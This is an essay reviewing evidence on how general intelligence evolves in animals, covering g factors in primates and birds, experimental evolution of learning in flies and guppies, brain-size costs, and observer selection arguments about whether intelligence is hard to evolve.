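| Monkey | Finding hidden food | Opening a latch | Learning a colour rule |
|---|---|---|---|
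| A | 9 | 7 | 6 |
| B | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| C | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| D | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| E | 3 | 3 | 5 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that the monkeys' scores on two tests have the same order and relative spacing, and a correlation of 0 that the scores have no straight-line relationship. Here the correlations are 0.75 (food and latch), 0.45 (food and colour) and 0.55 (latch and colour). Because all three are positive, a single number for each monkey, close to its average score, captures much of the variation (73% for the best such number).

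This percentage can mislead because it depends on the number of tests as well as on how strongly they correlate. If the three tests were unrelated, it would still be 33%, because each would contribute a third of the variation. When there are k tests and every correlation equals r, the share is (1 + (k − 1)r) ÷ k. In humans, g typically explains about 40% of the variation, which with ten tests would correspond to an average correlation of 0.33.

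*General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* also points out that a g factor describes a group, not an individual. A colony of identical monkeys would have no g factor, however general their minds were, because their scores would not differ. But monkeys with entirely separate skills could show a g factor if the healthier or hungrier ones tried harder at everything. Correlated scores among AI models likewise describe the group of models, not any single model.

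Two tests can correlate across species without correlating within them. Suppose the monkeys of one species average 8 on both tests and those of another average 4, but within each species the monkeys that do well on one test do no better than the rest on the other. The correlation across species suggests that the two abilities evolved together. If the tests also correlated within a species, that would suggest that something makes certain individuals better at both. If that something is genetic, selection for one ability will tend to improve the other.

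### Individuals of the same species

Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, review the evidence on animals, starting with the puzzle of why general intelligence would evolve. A module, a mental mechanism dedicated to one kind of problem, can produce the right response quickly and reliably. An animal that relies on a general ability has to learn what to do, may learn something useless, and probably needs more brain tissue. Burkart and colleagues therefore treat a mind made of modules as the likely starting point for vertebrates, and ask whether there is evidence of general ability as well.

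Burkart and colleagues conclude that studies of rodents and primates are consistent with general intelligence, but that a g factor alone doesn't establish it. Researchers need to check that the factor reflects reasoning and flexibility rather than, for example, boldness. Such checks are increasingly common in rodents. Grossman and colleagues (2007), for instance, gave mice a stress-reducing drug. The mice explored more, but their general learning ability did not improve. Burkart and colleagues found few comparable checks in primates or birds.

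To explain the puzzle, they propose that general learning helps when young animals can learn from others. A young orangutan that follows its mother finds the right fruits and sees how to open them, so it wastes less time on useless discoveries. They also distinguish primary modules, which develop automatically, from secondary modules, which are skills that become automatic after an animal learns them, as reading does for people. An adult animal's specialised skill may therefore come from general learning.

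In their commentary *Domains of generality*, Buskell and Halina argue that the review uses "general intelligence" in several different senses, so evidence for one may not support an explanation of another. This is a serious problem because flexible behaviour, a g factor and a shared mechanism could each exist without the others. Other commentators prefer the "cognitive buffer" hypothesis, in which selection favours general intelligence directly because it helps animals cope with new or unpredictable conditions. Octopuses are a good case for this hypothesis because they hatch without parents to learn from, but it is unclear how general their intelligence is.

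A g factor can also arise without any general ability. If every test draws on several small, separate skills, tests that share some of them will correlate. Burkart and colleagues discuss another possibility, in which abilities start out separate and help one another during development. Better memory might make it easier to learn a rule, for example, and knowing the rule might free memory for something else. The adult would then have a fairly general mind, even though no single mechanism produced that generality.

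Another difficulty is that the correlations are small. Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, combined 555 correlations between pairs of abilities and found an average of 0.185, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.087 to 0.287. They call this relatively weak support for general intelligence. At that average, an animal's score on one test accounts for only about 3% of the variation in its score on another (0.185 squared).

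They also warn that the usual statistical methods can give spurious results. With five tests and an average correlation of 0.185, the formula above gives a first factor that explains 35% of the variation. This is less impressive than it sounds, because unrelated tests would give 20%, and chance pushes that figure higher in a small sample.

Unreliable tests could make the relationship look weaker than it is. The observed correlation equals the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities, where a reliability of 1 means that a test has no random error. If both tests had a reliability of 0.4, an observed correlation of 0.185 would imply a true one of about 0.46. Tests of animals may well be unreliable. Troisi et al. (2021) tested up to 32 wild great tits and found no evidence of a correlation even between two tests of spatial ability, or between two tests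 of flexibility. The tests may have been noisy, or those given the same name may have measured different skills.

Repeated testing helps to separate these explanations. In *Individual Differences in Great Ape Cognition Across Time and Domains*, Bohn, Völter and colleagues (2026) gave six tasks to 48 great apes in ten sessions over a year and a half. Stable differences between individuals predicted performance better than passing conditions or group membership, so the tests did measure something lasting. But Bohn told Discover Wildlife, in *Researchers tested the cognitive ability of apes* (2026), that the abilities did not cluster as would be expected in humans. Noise is therefore not the only reason animal data look less orderly than human data.

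Results for chimpanzees also depend on the study. Amici, Barney and colleagues (2012), in *A Modular Mind?*, cite work by Esther Herrmann and colleagues in which a single factor could not account for chimpanzees' performance on 15 tasks. William Hopkins and colleagues (2014) gave much the same tests to 99 chimpanzees, found a general factor and estimated that it was partly heritable. Flaim and Blaisdell (2024), in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons*, report a general factor in a bird that few people consider especially clever. If mice and pigeons both have one, a modest degree of generality may be old and widespread. That would make general intelligence easier to evolve, but a g factor in a clever animal would then not be evidence that generality had evolved independently in its lineage.

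### Abilities that rise together across species

Comparisons between species give stronger support for generality. *Do some taxa have better domain-general cognition than others* (Deaner, van Schaik and Johnson, 2006) combined many laboratory studies of primates and found that some groups, especially great apes, did better than others across different kinds of task. It found no group that was unusually good at only one kind.

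Reader, Hager and Laland (2011), in *The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence*, looked at behaviour outside formal tests. They searched more than 4,000 articles published over 75 years for reports of primates inventing new behaviour, learning from others, using tools and extracting hidden food. They added published records of deception and corrected the totals for how much researchers had studied each species. Across 62 species, all five measures correlated, and one factor explained over 65% of the variation. It still explained 53% after they allowed for shared ancestry.

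Reporting bias is a worry, because observers who expect apes to be clever may be more likely to notice and publish clever acts. Reader and colleagues tested for this by removing the great apes from the analysis, and the result held. They also excluded most behaviours that fell into two categories, such as an invention that involved a tool. Their general score also accounted for 36% of the variation in laboratory performance across 18 groups of primates, or 23% after adjusting for shared ancestry. Bias could still have some effect, but it would be a poor explanation for the match with laboratory tests.

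When Reader and colleagues placed the scores on the primate family tree, the simplest history was that scores rose four separate times, in capuchins, baboons, macaques and apes. This is probably the best evidence that selection has favoured something like general intelligence more than once. It suggests that social and technical problem-solving improved together in these lineages. Group size did not predict the general score, which counts against social rivalry as the main cause, although group size is a crude measure of social complexity.

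The four rises all began with a primate's brain and grasping hands, so they are not fully independent trials. Hands alone might explain why tool use correlates with extracting food, the strongest correlation between any two measures (0.74), but they are less likely to explain why either correlates with deception. Reader and colleagues also acknowledge that separate modules could have evolved together, and that they did not measure spatial ability, a well-known candidate for a specialised skill.

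Amici and colleagues analysed individual scores from seven primate species on 17 tasks and found a more mixed result. Differences between species in overall performance and differences specific to one kind of task were about equally important. Primate minds may therefore contain both shared mechanisms and special skills, as Reader and colleagues also suspect.

### The case for special skills

The psychologist Sara Shettleworth has long argued for studying animal minds as adaptations to particular ways of life. On this view, researchers should first ask what information a species needs, since selection doesn't favour abilities that the species doesn't use. Shettleworth accepts that many animals share basic processes such as learning by association, but expects evolution to add specialised mechanisms to them.

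David Sherry and Daniel Schacter (1987) argued that one memory mechanism may not be enough. Many songbirds learn a song when young and must keep it largely unchanged for life, while a bird that stores food has to update its memory every time it hides or eats a seed. A memory system that is good at one of these jobs would be bad at the other, so selection should favour separate systems. This argument is convincing only for tasks that make conflicting demands.

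Dornhaus cites a study of reef fish as evidence that one cognitive ability does not predict others well. Simon Gingins and Redouan Bshary (2016) tested the cleaner wrasse, which eats parasites off larger fish and has to manage its relations with these "clients". It did better than related species on tasks that resembled its work as a cleaner, but not on a test of spatial learning. Shettleworth's approach would predict this result. However, the study compared species within one family of fish, so it shouldn't outweigh the opposite pattern in primates.

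Some animals also solve a hard problem but fail what seems to be an easier version of it. Reed warblers, for example, reject cuckoo eggs but raise cuckoo chicks. According to Dornhaus, this is probably because egg recognition works so well that the birds seldom need a second defence. If warblers removed nine out of ten cuckoo eggs, the ability to recognise a cuckoo chick would be useful only a tenth as often.

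Learning what a chick looks like could even be harmful. Arnon Lotem (1993) pointed out that a bird whose first nest contained only a cuckoo would learn the wrong appearance and reject its own young in later years. So the warbler's failure doesn't necessarily mean its brain couldn't learn to tell the chicks apart. But a bird that understood what a cuckoo was would not need a separate defence against the chick. The failure is good evidence that egg recognition is a special skill, but weak evidence about the rest of the warbler's mind.

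Examples of inflexible animal behaviour can become exaggerated in retelling. Burkart and colleagues mention digging wasps, which are said to restart a fixed sequence of nest-building actions whenever someone interrupts it. Fred Keijzer (2013) traced the history of a similar wasp story and found that writers had left out observations of wasps that eventually changed their behaviour.

### Self-control and the size of the brain

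Evan MacLean and colleagues (2014), in *The evolution of self-control*, gave the same two tests to 567 animals from 36 species, mostly primates but also birds, rodents, carnivores and elephants. In one test, an animal learned to take food from the open end of an opaque tube. The experimenters then replaced the tube with a transparent one, and the animal had to resist reaching straight for the visible food. In the other test, they repeatedly hid food in one place, then moved it to another while the animal watched. The animal had to avoid searching the old place.

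Absolute brain size predicted performance much better than brain size relative to the body. Among primates, species with more varied diets also did better, but species living in larger groups did not. Similarly, Reader and colleagues' general score was associated with the absolute size of the neocortex and with two measures of the neocortex's share of the brain, but not with how large the neocortex was compared with what would be expected for the brain's size.

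This affects how to interpret the evidence on changes in brain size over time, most of which is about relative size. A lineage whose bodies and brains grew in step would show no increase in relative brain size, but its members might still have become more capable. The lack of a trend in relative brain size in most orders of mammals is therefore weaker evidence against rising intelligence than it seems.

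Absolute brain size is a poor predictor of performance across distantly related groups, however. Kabadayi and colleagues (2016) found that ravens, jackdaws and New Caledonian crows did about as well as great apes on the transparent tube test, despite having far smaller brains. Jelbert and colleagues (2016) found that New Caledonian crows were more likely to pass the other test after learning to follow food in a moving human hand, so some animals may have failed it for reasons unrelated to self-control.

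The number of neurons may explain the crows' success. Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues (2016) counted about 1.2 billion neurons in the pallium of a raven, whose whole brain weighs about 14 g. A capuchin's cortex has a similar number, in a brain of about 52 g. Neuron number is probably a better guide than brain weight when comparing birds with mammals, but researchers have counts for far fewer species, and neurons in different groups may not contribute equally. Even among mammals, brains of similar weight can have very different compositions. *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals* reports that monkeys and apes have about twice as much neocortex as carnivores for a brainstem region of the same size.

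Self-control is also only one ability, so a brain measure that predicts it may not predict planning or reasoning. MacLean and colleagues' results don't show that the species with the most self-control had the most general minds.

### How much human generality comes from culture

Humans solve a wider range of problems than any other animal, but no individual works out most of the solutions. In 1861, members of the Burke and Wills expedition starved in the Australian interior, where the Yandruwandha people lived well. The explorers ate nardoo, a local fern, apparently without taking all the steps needed to make it safe. They had the same kind of brain as the Yandruwandha, but lacked the knowledge those people had accumulated over many generations. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich uses such cases to argue that human success depends more on culture than on individual cleverness.

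Experiments with children partly support this. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* describes how Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and children aged two and a half. The children and chimpanzees did about equally well on physical problems, but the children did far better on social ones. The human advantage may therefore begin with learning from other people. But the children's brains were still developing, while most of the chimpanzees were much older, so similar scores don't show that human and chimpanzee brains are equally good at physical reasoning.

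Lewis Dean and colleagues (2012) tested whether groups could build on what their members discovered. They gave groups of children, chimpanzees and capuchins a puzzle box with three stages, each harder than the last and with a better reward. In five of the eight groups of children, at least two children reached the last stage. Only one of 33 chimpanzees reached it, and no capuchins did. The successful children tended to teach, imitate and share rewards, which the chimpanzees and capuchins did little or not at all.

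Language also provides abilities that might seem to come from the individual brain alone. Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues (2011) studied deaf adults in Nicaragua who had grown up without a conventional language, spoken or signed. These adults held jobs and used money, but could not reliably match the number of objects in sets larger than three. This suggests that exact counting requires a cultural invention as well as a human brain.

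Culture alone does not give an ape human abilities, though. Kanzi, a bonobo raised among people who used a keyboard of symbols, learned hundreds of the symbols and could follow many spoken requests, but never developed anything like adult human language. Something in the human brain, whether better reasoning, better imitation or a readiness for language, allows children to learn far more from the same surroundings.

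It is hard to say how much of human generality comes from individual ability and how much from culture, because each makes the other more useful. *The reach of gene–culture coevolution in animals* describes a feedback loop in which useful traditions favour better learners, who can then maintain more traditions. Comparisons between species offer some support for this, but they cannot easily show whether the traditions or the better learners came first. The source of recent gains is clearer. People have gone from stone tools to computers within the past 50,000 years without any increase in brain size, so nearly all of that improvement came from culture.

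Social learning and individual problem-solving may have evolved together in primates generally. Social learning had a correlation of 0.82 with Reader and colleagues' general factor, which was among the highest of their measures and slightly above that for innovation. Selection for learning from others may therefore have improved individual problem-solving too, long before any primate had cumulative culture.

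## When intelligence pays for itself

An adult human's brain makes up about 2% of body weight but uses about 20% of the body's energy at rest, according to Kawecki, in *Evolutionary Ecology of Learning*. In infants, the brain's share can reach 50%. Energy used by the brain can't go to growth, eggs or fighting infection, so selection favours a better brain only where it leads to more offspring overall. Biologists have a fairly clear idea of when this is true of flexible learning, and they have tested parts of that idea by breeding insects and fish. They know much less about when it is true of general intelligence.

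### The price of learning

An animal that can learn has to grow and maintain the necessary nerve tissue even if it never learns anything. Dornhaus calls these demands constitutive costs, and contrasts them with induced costs, such as the energy for firing neurons, which arise only when the animal uses the ability. Learning also takes time that the animal could have spent feeding, and beginners make mistakes. Some young birds die soon after leaving the nest because they are still bad at finding food.

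Animals seem to grow brain tissue sparingly, as expected if it takes a lot of energy. *Evolutionary ecology of intraspecific brain size variation* (Gonda, Herczeg and Merilä, 2013) describes an experiment in which young fish of the salmon family grew a larger cerebellum when a single rock was added to their tank. Guppies raised in captivity, where they face fewer challenges, have smaller brains than wild ones.

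Large brains also take a long time to grow and fill with useful knowledge. A female chimpanzee usually has her first baby at about 13, and then one every five or six years. Lefebvre, Reader and Boire (2007), in *The Evolution of Encephalization*, note that individuals of large-brained species tend to leave fewer descendants in a given time. They weigh this against a possible advantage called behavioural drive. Flexible animals try new foods and move into new places, which exposes them to new selection pressures, so their lineages may evolve faster and split into more species. If so, the average brain size of a group could rise because large-brained species split more often, even if selection within each species did not favour larger brains. Slow breeding works against this, and it is unclear which effect is stronger.

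The inborn skills of cactus bees and the learned skills of bumblebees have different advantages. A cactus bee wastes little time and makes few mistakes with its one cactus, while a young bumblebee may take quite a while to learn even what a flower is. But the bumblebee can live in many more places and change its diet when one kind of flower fails. Which strategy is better depends on the environment. The cactus bee's is better as long as the cactus stays common and its flowers stay the same.

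Both kinds of bee could live in the same valley and climate, yet one would have a stable food supply and the other a changeable one. How changeable an animal's world is depends on how the things that affect it behave, including its prey, predators and rivals. Dornhaus concludes that nobody could predict from the physical environment alone which animals will rely on learning.

### How fast the world changes

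In 1991 the behavioural ecologist David Stephens argued that learning has an advantage when events change between generations but are regular within one (summarised in Bergman and Feldman, 1994, *On the Evolution of Learning*). On this account, the common claim that learning is useful in a changing world is only half right. Selection can build in a behaviour that stays best for thousands of generations, so animals don't need to learn it. But if the best behaviour changes from one moment to the next, whatever an animal learned yesterday is useless today.

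Sticklebacks fit this pattern. Those near lake bottoms are good at learning landmarks, which stay put long enough to be useful, while those in open water have no reliable landmarks and did not evolve the skill.

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates the trade-off. Suppose an animal makes 100 choices in its life, each between a good option and a bad one, and its number of offspring is proportional to the share it gets right. A learner gets half of its first 20 choices right and 95% of the rest, for a total of 86. Maintaining its brain reduces its score from 0.86 to 0.81. A fixed type instead follows an inherited rule, and is always right if the rule still holds and always wrong if it doesn't. Its average score is therefore the share of generations in which the rule holds, so learning is better if that share is below 81%.

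If the learner makes only 25 choices in its life, it makes most of them as a beginner. It gets 14.75 right on average, or 59%, and scores 0.54. The inherited rule would have to fail almost half the time before learning was worthwhile.

| Choices in a life | What changes | Learner | Fixed type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Rule holds in 90% of generations | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 100 | Rule holds in 70% of generations | 0.81 | 0.70 |
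| 25 | Rule holds in 70% of generations | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| 25 | Rule holds in 50% of generations | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 100 | Good option changes at random before every choice | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Occasional changes within a lifetime hurt a learner less than constant ones. If the good option switches once, halfway through 100 choices, the learner still scores 0.72, even if it has to start learning again from nothing.

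Average scores can understate the advantage of learning, because one disastrous generation can undo many good ones. Suppose the fixed type still scores 0.2 when its rule fails, and the rule holds in 85% of generations. Its average score is then 0.88, higher than the learner's 0.81. But if the rule fails for the whole lineage at once, the scores multiply across generations, and the fixed type's long-run rate is only about 0.79. The learner, with a steady 0.81, eventually overtakes it.

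The model also leaves out how many different situations an animal faces. Even in a world that never changed, an animal that met hundreds of kinds of food, rival and hiding place would need an inborn response to each if it could not learn. Learning might then be more efficient than inheriting them all. This variety may be closer to the conditions that favour general intelligence, but it is even harder to measure than the rate of change, which is already difficult. Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019), in *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment*, report that theorists agree on the importance of predictability and timescale, but can mean markedly different things by "change" in different models.

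### Flies bred to learn

Fruit flies can go through a generation in two weeks, so researchers can change the conditions and watch what evolves. Mery (2003), in *Experimental Evolutionary Biology of Learning in Drosophila melanogaster*, describes the best-known experiment of this kind, which he ran with Tadeusz Kawecki. In every generation, 150 flies from each of eight populations could lay eggs on either orange or pineapple jelly. For the first three hours, one of the two contained quinine, which flies find bitter. The researchers then replaced both with fresh, quinine-free jelly, and did so again three hours later. They bred the next generation only from eggs laid in the last three hours on the flavour that had not been bitter.

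The bitter flavour alternated between generations, so an inborn preference for orange or pineapple gave no lasting advantage. This is close to Stephens's condition, since the right choice changed every generation but stayed the same within a fly's life. Eight control populations went through the same routine without quinine.

At first the flies showed no sign of remembering which flavour had been bitter. From about generation 15, the selected flies consistently avoided that flavour. Their untrained preferences did not differ from those of the controls, so they had evolved better learning rather than a new inborn taste. The control flies could also learn, but they needed more training, and most of their avoidance was gone after an hour, while the selected flies still showed some after three hours.

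Selection for this one narrow task also improved a broader ability to associate things with unpleasant experiences. The selected flies learned to choose between apple and tomato, which they had never encountered, and did better in a test in which an odour signalled violent shaking. It is less clear how broad that ability was, because both tests involved smell. A test with colours would have been a stronger check.

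Kawecki reviews what the selected flies lost. Researchers measured how well the larvae competed for food by raising them with larvae of a white-eyed strain on too little food for all of them. Control flies made up about 80% of the survivors, but selected flies made up only about 55%. Selected flies also had shorter lifespans than controls, by 15% in females and 10% in males. The shorter lifespans probably matter little in nature, where few flies reach old age, but being worse at competing for food could matter a great deal wherever food is scarce. With plenty of food, the selected flies survived to adulthood and grew as well as the controls.

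Crosses between the populations ruled out inbreeding in small populations as the cause of these losses, though only for the larvae. Experiments in the opposite direction make the link more convincing, because flies bred to survive on poor food or to live longer became worse at learning. Burger, Kolß and colleagues (2008), in *Learning ability and longevity*, found that the long-lived flies learned almost 40% less well than their controls when young. Using the ability also seems to harm flies, since Mery reports that the selected flies suffered from learning as well as from having the ability to learn.

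In other insects, better learning seems to have fewer drawbacks. Liefting, Rohmann and colleagues (2019), in *What are the costs of learning?*, studied parasitic wasps bred for fast learning and found no loss of lifespan or fertility. The only sign that the ability was a disadvantage even when unused was that the wasps slowly drifted back towards ordinary learning once selection stopped. So the fly results show that better learning can have drawbacks, but not that it always does.

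Dunlap and Stephens (2009), in *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*, tested Stephens's idea more directly. They also had flies choose where to lay eggs, but over 30 generations they separately varied how reliably a fly's early experience showed it which surface to use later, and how often the best surface stayed the same from one generation to the next. Learning improved where experience was reliable and the best surface kept changing, but selection acted against learning where experience was unreliable and the best surface stayed the same. This is the strongest evidence that change alone is not enough to favour learning. According to Cognition on the Wing's *experimental evolution of cognition*, Dunlap's laboratory lost its evolved populations in the pandemic shutdown, so nobody can test those flies for other abilities.

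One result seems to contradict Stephens. Mery and Kawecki (2004), in *The effect of learning on experimental evolution of resource preference*, asked whether learning would evolve in flies even if the same choice were always right, and Mery's thesis reports that it can. This is probably because the flies' inborn preferences were still far from ideal, so learning could improve their choices. As inborn preferences improved, learning would help less, and its benefits might no longer outweigh its disadvantages.

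Learning can also change how quickly an inborn preference evolves. The flies in this experiment started with a slight inborn preference for orange, on which they laid about 57% of their eggs. When orange was always the right choice, a chance to learn slowed the evolution of a stronger inborn preference for it, perhaps because learning led most flies to orange whatever their genes. When pineapple was right, a chance to learn sped up the evolution of an inborn preference for it. Kawecki suggests that flies with a slightly stronger liking for pineapple tried it more often, found that it was good and so gained the most from learning.

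Selection can also favour learning about some things and not others. *Origins of Knowledge* describes a later experiment in which Dunlap and Stephens paired a bad taste with either a colour or an odour for dozens of generations of flies. The past reliability of each association affected which one the flies learned well. This is a reason not to read too much into Mery's broad improvement. The ability to learn may become more general when the other things an animal could learn don't affect selection, and more specialised when some of them are misleading.

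Better learning may bring benefits that have little to do with food. Zimmer (2014) reports an experiment in which Brian Hollis and Kawecki forced male flies into monogamy, so they no longer had to compete for females. After a few dozen generations, the males had become worse at learning, so competition for mates had apparently been maintaining that ability. This lends some support to Dornhaus's idea that sexual selection shaped the human mind, although the experiment concerns how well males find and court mates, not the evolution of a showy trait.

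### Guppies bred for larger brains

Mery and Kawecki selected flies only for learning, whereas Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues bred guppies for brain size to see whether better learning would follow. They could weigh a guppy's brain only after killing it, so they let each pair breed first, then kept the offspring of the parents with the largest or smallest brains for their body length. *Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies* describes three separate stocks of 75 pairs each, with one large-brained and one small-brained line from every stock.

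The lines diverged quickly. Relative brain size differed by 9% after two generations, according to *Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish*, and by about 15% after five. Wild guppies must therefore carry substantial inherited variation in brain size, so a lack of suitable mutations is probably not what keeps their brains small.

In the first results, published in 2013, large-brained females did better than small-brained ones at learning to tell two symbols from four for a food reward. Larger brains also had drawbacks. The large-brained fish had smaller guts, by about 20% in males and 8% in females, and about 19% fewer young in their first brood. *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity, digestive efficiency* reports that they did not make up for their smaller guts by eating more readily or digesting better, and that the females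 grew more slowly when young.

The drawbacks of larger brains were easier to establish than the benefit. Susan Healy and Candy Rowe challenged the conclusion that larger brains had made the fish better learners, which Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) defended in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*. One reason for doubt is that the fish also differed in temperament. Kotrschal, Lievens and colleagues (2014) found in *Artificial selection on relative brain size reveals a positive genetic correlation* that large-brained guppies were bolder and quicker to explore. A bold fish may do well in a strange tank because it is less frightened, even if it learns no faster.

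Later tests have mostly supported the benefit, but with limits. Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2014), in *A larger brain confers a benefit*, found that large-brained males learned the way through a maze to a female faster, so the advantage extended beyond females and counting. *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* tested 96 females on a task in which the rewarded option kept switching. Fish with larger brains learned and remembered better, but they were no more likely to discover the efficient strategy of switching as soon as the reward stopped. A larger brain improved the learning they already did but did not give them a more general way to solve the problem.

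*Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* tested whether the ability was useful, and found that large-brained females survived better when they lived with a predator, but large-brained males did not. Survival is more relevant to evolution than scores in learning tests. But all these studies used the same selected lines, so an unrelated gene that happened to spread along with large brains could have affected every result, although having three pairs of lines makes this less likely.

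### Paying for a large brain

The guppies' smaller guts fit the expensive-tissue hypothesis, which Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed in 1995 to explain the large human brain. They suggested that a better diet let human ancestors manage with a smaller gut, and that the energy saved supported a larger brain. The evidence from other mammals is much weaker. Ana Navarrete, Carel van Schaik and Karin Isler (2011) compared 100 species and found that, after allowing for body fat, those with larger brains did not have smaller guts.

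Isler and van Schaik's broader expensive-brain hypothesis holds that a larger brain can evolve only if the animal takes in more energy or uses less for something else, such as digestion, movement, growth or reproduction. A steady food supply matters especially, because the brain needs energy even when food is scarce. On this view, regular shortages should keep brains small.

The cognitive-buffer hypothesis predicts nearly the opposite. If a large brain helps an animal find food when its usual supply fails, large brains should be most valuable where shortages are regular. Surviving those shortages also lengthens the animal's life, which gives it more time to make up for a slow childhood. Evidence from birds supports this. Daniel Sol and colleagues (2005) examined more than 600 releases of birds outside their native range and found that species with larger brains for their body size were more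 likely to establish themselves.

Evidence from seasonal habitats suggests that both hypotheses are partly right. Janneke van Woerden and colleagues found that lemurs and their relatives have smaller brains where food is more seasonal, as the expensive-brain hypothesis predicts. In Old World monkeys and apes, they found that the diets of large-brained species varied less than their surroundings, which suggests that large brains helped buffer them against seasonal change. Trevor Fristoe and Carlos Botero (2019) found that birds cope with living year-round in harsh, variable places in at least two ways. Some have large brains, while others have small brains, large guts and many young, and live on plentiful but poor food.

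Selection therefore favours learning when the best behaviour changes between generations, when experience is a reliable guide within a lifetime, and when the animal lives long enough to use what it learns. It favours a large brain if the animal can also feed it through the worst part of the year and has no less demanding way to cope. Where these conditions no longer hold, brains should shrink, as they apparently did in some bats and migratory birds. These conditions explain why distantly related animals with similar ways of life might evolve intelligence separately, but they do not amount to general selection for intelligence.

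### Whether intelligence limits itself

*Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* (Arold, 2021) argues that human-like intelligence undermines itself as it evolves. Arold accepts that large brains need a lot of energy but thinks this problem eases with time, because cleverer animals can find richer food or process it better. The more serious obstacle, in Arold's view, is the growing harm done by the social and emotional complexity that comes with high intelligence.

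One of Arold's examples is capuchin monkeys, which get food that most animals can't reach but also spend a lot of time on complicated and sometimes harmful social games. Fights with other capuchins are their leading cause of death. Arold also sees mental illness as a drawback of complex brains. In the gene behind Huntington's disease, for instance, more copies of a repeated stretch of DNA seem to help the early nervous system form but also raise the risk of the disease.

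These examples show that intelligent animals have problems, but they don't show that the problems increase fast enough with intelligence to stop it evolving. Meerkats also kill one another at a high rate, and few people would consider them as intelligent as capuchins. Harm affects selection only if it reduces the number of descendants, and Huntington's disease usually begins in middle age, when most people who will have children have already had them. A better test would be whether the most intelligent capuchins leave fewer young than their less intelligent neighbours.

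Arold's most interesting case is a group of long-tailed macaques on islands in Thailand, which crack shellfish with stones. They do this so well that they have severely depleted the shellfish, and the remaining ones are smaller. If this continues, the skill may stop being worth the effort, so intelligence can indeed remove its own reward. But until the shellfish are nearly gone, a macaque that is good with stones still eats better than the others, and selection favours it even while the whole group runs short of food. Depletion would also favour macaques that could work out how to get other food, so it might increase the value of general intelligence while making this one skill useless.

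Arold suggests that humans got past these obstacles because their brains grew very quickly while they still lived far apart, at about ten people per 100 square kilometres, and had few neighbours to fight. But they also had fewer people to learn from, so living far apart could have held back cumulative culture at least as much as it protected them from one another.

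## What the existence of only one technological species shows

The existence of only one technological species is hard to interpret. Simpson, Mayr and Lineweaver all took it as a sign that such species are very unlikely to evolve. But we could not have found a count of zero, because we are a technological species ourselves. The first species to develop technology may also prevent others from doing so.

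### What every observer would find

In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) compare two kinds of world. In one, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human-level intelligence, and most planets with life reach it. In the other, evolution needs so much luck that human-level intelligence arises on only one in 10^1000 planets with life.

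Whether intelligence is easy or hard to evolve, everyone who looks into their own origins will find that evolution produced it on their planet. Suppose a million planets have life, and that astronomers evolve on 900,000 of them in an easy world but on only one in a hard world. In both worlds, every astronomer can trace an unbroken line of ancestors. This is an observer selection effect, a bias that arises because only planets where intelligent observers evolved have anyone to look into their origins.

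The comparison assumes a universe large enough for intelligent life to evolve somewhere even in the hard world. If there were only a million planets with life, and each had a one in 10^1000 chance of evolving intelligence, there would almost certainly be no intelligent life, so our existence would be strong evidence that intelligence is easier to evolve than that. But the universe may be infinite, in which case even odds that low would produce intelligent life somewhere.

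The bias also hides the difficulty of everything else our ancestors needed, including the origin of life, complex cells and nervous systems. It can even make evolution appear to progress towards us. The Earth scientist Andrew Watson explains that appearance this way in a passage quoted in Centauri Dreams' *Life as Rarity in the Cosmos* (2008), and his point is close to Lineweaver's about elephants and their trunks.

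### Two rules for reasoning from our own existence

Whether our existence is evidence about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve depends on an unsettled question in philosophy. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the question with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. Everyone knows these rules, and you see that the number on your own door is 10 or lower. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

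Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you should reason as if you were a random member of a group of observers, called the reference class. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. If you then see that you are in one of the first ten rooms, heads becomes 100 times as likely as tails, because everyone is in those rooms if the coin landed heads, but only 1% of people are if it landed tails.

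The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) adds that your existence is a reason to favour possibilities with more observers. Tails creates 100 times as many people as heads, so under SIA it starts out 100 times as likely. Finding yourself in the first ten rooms cancels this advantage, so heads and tails are equally likely.

If the reference class is evolved intelligent beings, SSA gives no reason to prefer the easy world to the hard one, since every member of the class comes from a planet where intelligence evolved. SIA multiplies the odds of the easy world by 10^1000, because that world contains that many times as many observers like us. Even if other evidence favoured the hard world by a trillion trillion to one, someone who accepted SIA should still bet ten billion dollars to win a cent that the hard world was not real.

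However, SIA seems to favour a moderate difficulty, where intelligence takes billions of years but evolves fairly reliably, over the easiest possible evolution. We arrived 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed, and if intelligence usually evolved quickly, there would be fewer late arrivals like us. We also see no aliens, so SIA favours explanations in which civilisations are common but seldom spread between the stars.

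SIA can outweigh almost any biological evidence, so it is reasonable to be suspicious of it. It also implies that anyone who thinks there is even a tiny chance that infinitely many observers like us exist should become certain that they do. Some philosophers accept this implication, but those who reject it need to look for evidence that the selection effect hasn't distorted.

### Evidence from outside our own ancestry

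Echolocation is a simple example of such evidence. Suppose we start out thinking it equally likely that echolocation evolves on 1% of planets with observers and that it evolves on all of them. Finding that bats and dolphins have it makes the second hypothesis 100 times as likely as the first, even under SSA, because we would have been here to ask the question whether or not any animal on Earth could echolocate.

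The same reasoning applies to clever animals that are not our ancestors, such as crows and octopuses. Human existence required intelligence to evolve in our own line, but not in theirs. Their intelligence therefore gives us information that our own cannot, and counts against the idea that evolving a crow's abilities from a simple nervous system takes extraordinary luck. Shulman and Bostrom have several reservations about how far this argument goes.

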